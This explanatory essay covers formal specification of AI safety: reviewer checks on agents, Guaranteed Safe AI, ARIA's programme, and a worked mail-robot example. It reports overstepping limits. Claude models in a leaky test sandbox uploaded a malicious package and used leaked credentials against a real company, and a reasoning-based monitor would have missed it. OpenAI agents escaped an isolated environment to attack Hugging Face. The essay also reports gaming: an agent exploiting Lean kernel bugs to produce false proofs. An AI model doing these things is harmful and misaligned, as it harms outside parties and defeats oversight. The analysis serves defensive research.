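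Sah and colleagues measured this effect on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action against the policy. The reviews blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. The reviews also at least doubled the amount of text the models processed.

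The paper's abstract gives the 94% as a share of unsafe actions, but its introduction gives it as a share of conversations, which is less informative about how many unsafe actions got through. After three rejected attempts in a turn, the system accepted the last one by default so that the conversation could continue, and the researchers counted any resulting violation.

Agent-C's results on the same benchmark were very different. With Agent-C, even Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, completed 42.1% of the shop tasks within the policy. The type of check may partly explain the difference. Agent-C used a solver to evaluate a formula, whereas Sah and colleagues had the same small model that proposed an action judge it. But the two studies also used different simulated customers and different limits on conversation length. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking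 actions can increase success. Its checks were short Python functions that read a call's arguments and the database, and they stopped actions that would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

The figure of under 5% is therefore evidence about one kind of check on two weak models. Dantas and colleagues call it the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but they also say that it rests on a single study and needs replication. The evidence is graded moderate for two of their nine main claims and very low for the other seven.

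### When the environment assumption is false

Companies often test what a model can do in a cyberattack by giving it a fictional target on an isolated network. The isolation is an environment assumption, because an attack that is harmless inside the test would be a crime outside it.

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which this assumption failed. The prompts told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

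Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the network had been isolated as intended. The specification was also incomplete, since no prompt stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable.

The case also shows the risk of writing properties about a language model's beliefs. A belief program computes its degrees of belief and then acts on them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is what it writes in its reasoning, which may not be what determines its actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, covered three of the incidents. At that time the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated.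 By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. In another experiment, researchers replayed the moment when the model decided to upload the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

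Written instructions also had a limited effect. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the named systems came last in its input, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

A property about connections would have avoided the question of belief:

G ( connect(h) → h ∈ allowed )

Here h is the address of any machine the agent contacts, and "allowed" is a list fixed before the test. Software on the network can read the address exactly and refuse the connection, whatever the model has concluded about its surroundings. This check must run outside the agent and cover every route out, including connections made by code the model writes. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which relied on the models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

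## How much of safety can be specified formally?

It is easy to write a formal property such as "contact only the machines on this list", but much harder to write "the robot never injures a person", which most owners would consider the most important requirement. Researchers disagree about how much of such a requirement a formula can express, and about how useful a proof of the formula would be.

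### The ambitious view

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently powerful AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation.

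Checking the docking robot against a PCTL formula follows the same scheme, and the paper names PCTL as one possible language. But the paper's world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters for safety, and the specification may have to define harm. The authors grade specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | What the specification consists of |
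|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | English text that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | Formulas that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties |
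| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |

"The robot drives slowly near people" is at level 3, or level 4 if a neural network decides what counts as a person. A full formal version of "never injures a person" would be at level 6. The paper's sketch of a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" in its specification but gives no formula for it.

The main argument for trying to specify safety formally is that testing can't rule out failures, especially when someone is looking for them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also draw a comparison with bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

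Co-author Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, saying that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparisons with drugs and bridges support requiring numbers, but they don't show that the numbers must come from proofs. Drug makers get theirs from trials, and bridge engineers calculate loads and add a margin.

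Tegmark also describes a small success, in which software extracted the algorithm a neural network had learned for addition and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Unlike harm, however, addition has an exact definition.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. When Dalrymple launched it in 2024, the aim was to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

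The plan has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

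The programme's applications have moved from physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects that share £22 million to verify software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on Android devices. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of physical applications but is letting the first-round projects finish. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists another cybersecurity call that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a cut-off in October 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

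ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that harm is impossible to specify. But it leaves the ambitious view largely untested on physical systems.

### The sceptical view

A proof about a model applies to the world only to the extent that the model is accurate, and for many kinds of harm no adequate model exists. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of human RNA does. He welcomes AI that helps people write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

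Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. They give several replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model.

One way to handle an imperfect model is to include its uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but it requires a very good model. Suppose a robot's model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given second. Over an eight-hour shift, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 0.9999²⁸⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06. Raising it to 0.99 would require an error probability of about one in 2.9 million per second. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which depends partly on situations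 the modeller never thought of.

They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee needs a model that is right about every course of events the system could bring about, not just the one a harmful plan depends on.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe a similar asymmetry in computer security. One working exploit proves that a program is unsafe, but no list of passed tests proves that it is safe. They also prove that any automatic search that eventually stops if it finds nothing, including one that uses AI, will miss the exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs.

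A safety proof can cover every input, but it makes the deployed system safe only under four conditions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The underlying mathematical theory is consistent.
- The formal definition of safety says what people mean by it.
- The deployed system can do nothing that the model can't.

The last condition failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand but assumed that one service could only fetch software packages, when the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Nobody had tried to prove the environment safe, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid and would not have prevented the escape.

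Proofs about a model sometimes carry over to the real system. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) proves six impossibility results about learned models of games and extends five of them to the original games by exhaustively checking the relevant moves in the game software. This kind of check isn't possible for a hospital corridor, which has no complete list of possible moves.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a good defence of using models, but a weaker one of the word "guaranteed".

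### "The robot never injures a person"

Collisions are the easiest part of this requirement to formalise. The mail robot can't prevent people from walking into it, but it can be at rest when they do:

G ( contact → stopped )

Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.7 seconds to stop and travels 0.45 metres in that time. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.12 metres, so the robot must begin to stop when anyone comes within 1.57 metres.

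A short proof can establish the property for infinitely many runs by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is "the robot is at rest, or it can still stop before anyone reaches it". A docked robot satisfies this. If the program always starts braking while there is still enough time to stop, every later state satisfies it too, and the robot never touches anyone while moving.

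The proof assumes that the sensors detect everyone, the brakes work and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. For a child running at 3 m/s, the robot would need 2.55 metres. Slowing to 0.3 m/s would reduce that to 1.13 metres, but delivering the mail would take more than three times as long.

Real sensors sometimes miss people, so the owner might instead accept a small probability of a moving collision. With steps of one second, a limit of one in 10,000 per eight-hour shift is

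P≤0.0001 [ F≤28800 ( contact ∧ ¬stopped ) ]

Other kinds of injury are harder to capture:

| How the robot could injure someone | A possible property | What the property misses |
|---|---|---|
| It drives into them | The formula above | People who move faster than the model allows |
| It presses against them too hard | G ( contact → force ≤ limit ) | How much force a frail person can take |
| They trip over it while it is parked | G ( stopped → ¬near_stairs ) | Dark corridors and distracted people |
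| It blocks their escape from a fire | G ¬( stopped ∧ at_fire_door ) | Exits that nobody marked on the map |
| It brings them the wrong medicine | P≤0.001 [ F wrong_tray ] | Whether they take it, and what it does to them |
| They lose strength because it fetches everything for them | None | Everything |

These properties can also conflict. A robot that stops whenever someone comes near does very well on the first property, but it becomes a knee-high obstacle where people are walking. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this kind of problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Collisions while the robot is moving may be a reasonable measure of harm until a designer optimises the robot only to avoid them.

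The word "injures" is also vague. People disagree about whether a bruise counts, and the records can be ambiguous too. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) warns that the same run of an AI agent can produce several event logs, and that monitors reading them may give different results on whether the run violated the specification. If one log samples the robot's bumper every second and another every millisecond, a brief knock may appear only in the millisecond log.

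"Injures" implies a cause as well. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Suppose 3% of the patients on a ward are hurt in falls each week. The robot lights the floor as it drives, which reduces this to 2%, but another 0.5% are hurt when they trip over it. The total drops to 2.5%, so the robot meets such a specification even though it injures some patients itself.

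Both requirements can be formalised, although the comparison needs a logic such as HyperPCTL. Someone still has to decide which one the ward wants. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally settle such questions by collective deliberation.

### Specifying part of safety

A third position is to verify the properties that can be stated precisely and publish the rest as a list of what the guarantee doesn't cover. For the robot, that means giving the buyer the right-hand column of the table along with the formulas.

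Dalrymple and colleagues support this as a first step. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and machines that can't synthesise the DNA of certain pathogens. A program can check a DNA sequence against a fixed list of forbidden ones, but ruling out every sequence that could harm anyone would require knowledge of biology that Hatfield-Dodds says we don't have.

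Seshia and colleagues recommend writing properties for the whole system when its components are hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a person, so the robot's camera software has no exact specification. The collision property doesn't need one because it refers to contact and movement, and the model represents the camera's errors as probabilities.

Another option is to specify a stricter property than safety requires, such as "the robot never enters an occupied room". This avoids having to define injury by contact, but the robot would deliver much less mail.

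*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues for a similar range of choices in ordinary software. A team can begin with a few tests where a request is ambiguous, then add conditions on a function's output, and write a full specification only where the risk justifies it. Partial specifications already find real faults. Output conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Complete specifications are practical in some narrow areas. One system translated the published standards for 20 network formats into a specialised language and generated provably correct code from the result.

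This approach is limited because people can list only the omissions they know about. Nobody would have listed the fire door before someone saw the docking robot block it. A regulator might also treat a long list of verified properties as evidence that the robot is safe overall, which the list doesn't establish.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

AI systems now prove hard theorems in large numbers. Kang and Kim describe how OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematical problems and in October 2026 published more than 700 of the resulting manuscripts. Many include proofs in Lean, a language whose small central program, the kernel, checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the AI that found the proof.

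Kernels can have bugs too. In 2026, OpenAI used AI to find several in Lean, and one of its agents exploited one bug to produce two "proofs" of a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed these bugs before OpenAI built its catalogue.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) reported that an AI system called Aristotle had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős without help, producing a proof in Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct, because there seemed to be an issue with it.

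Mathematicians can at least compare a formal statement with the published problem, but a robot's owner usually has no such reference. Lahiri notes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. In one of Lahiri's examples, a program must find the elements that two lists share. The specification requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

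An automated check found the gap by changing the outputs in examples of correct behaviour and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The repaired specification requires that an element appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists.

Asking the user questions can help with programs as it does with formulas. TiCoder, a tool that asks about inputs on which candidate programs disagree, raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84% in a study of 15 professional developers. The problems were short, however, and a question about a ward full of patients would be harder to answer than one about two lists.

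Rozier already considered specification the main bottleneck when people did most of the work of verification. As proofs become easier to produce, specification makes up a larger share of the remaining work, and Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that proofs are harder for an AI to game than tests because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the program being verified, but an AI rewarded for finding proofs could still exploit a weak property, as in the empty-list example.

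Faster proofs also make it easier to improve a specification, because a team has a strong reason to keep its first formula when each proof takes an expert months. If a proof took minutes, the mail robot's owner could test the collision property with walking adults, running children and worn brakes in one afternoon, and see which speeds are safe in each case. The owner would still need to measure how fast people move in that corridor and how well the brakes hold.
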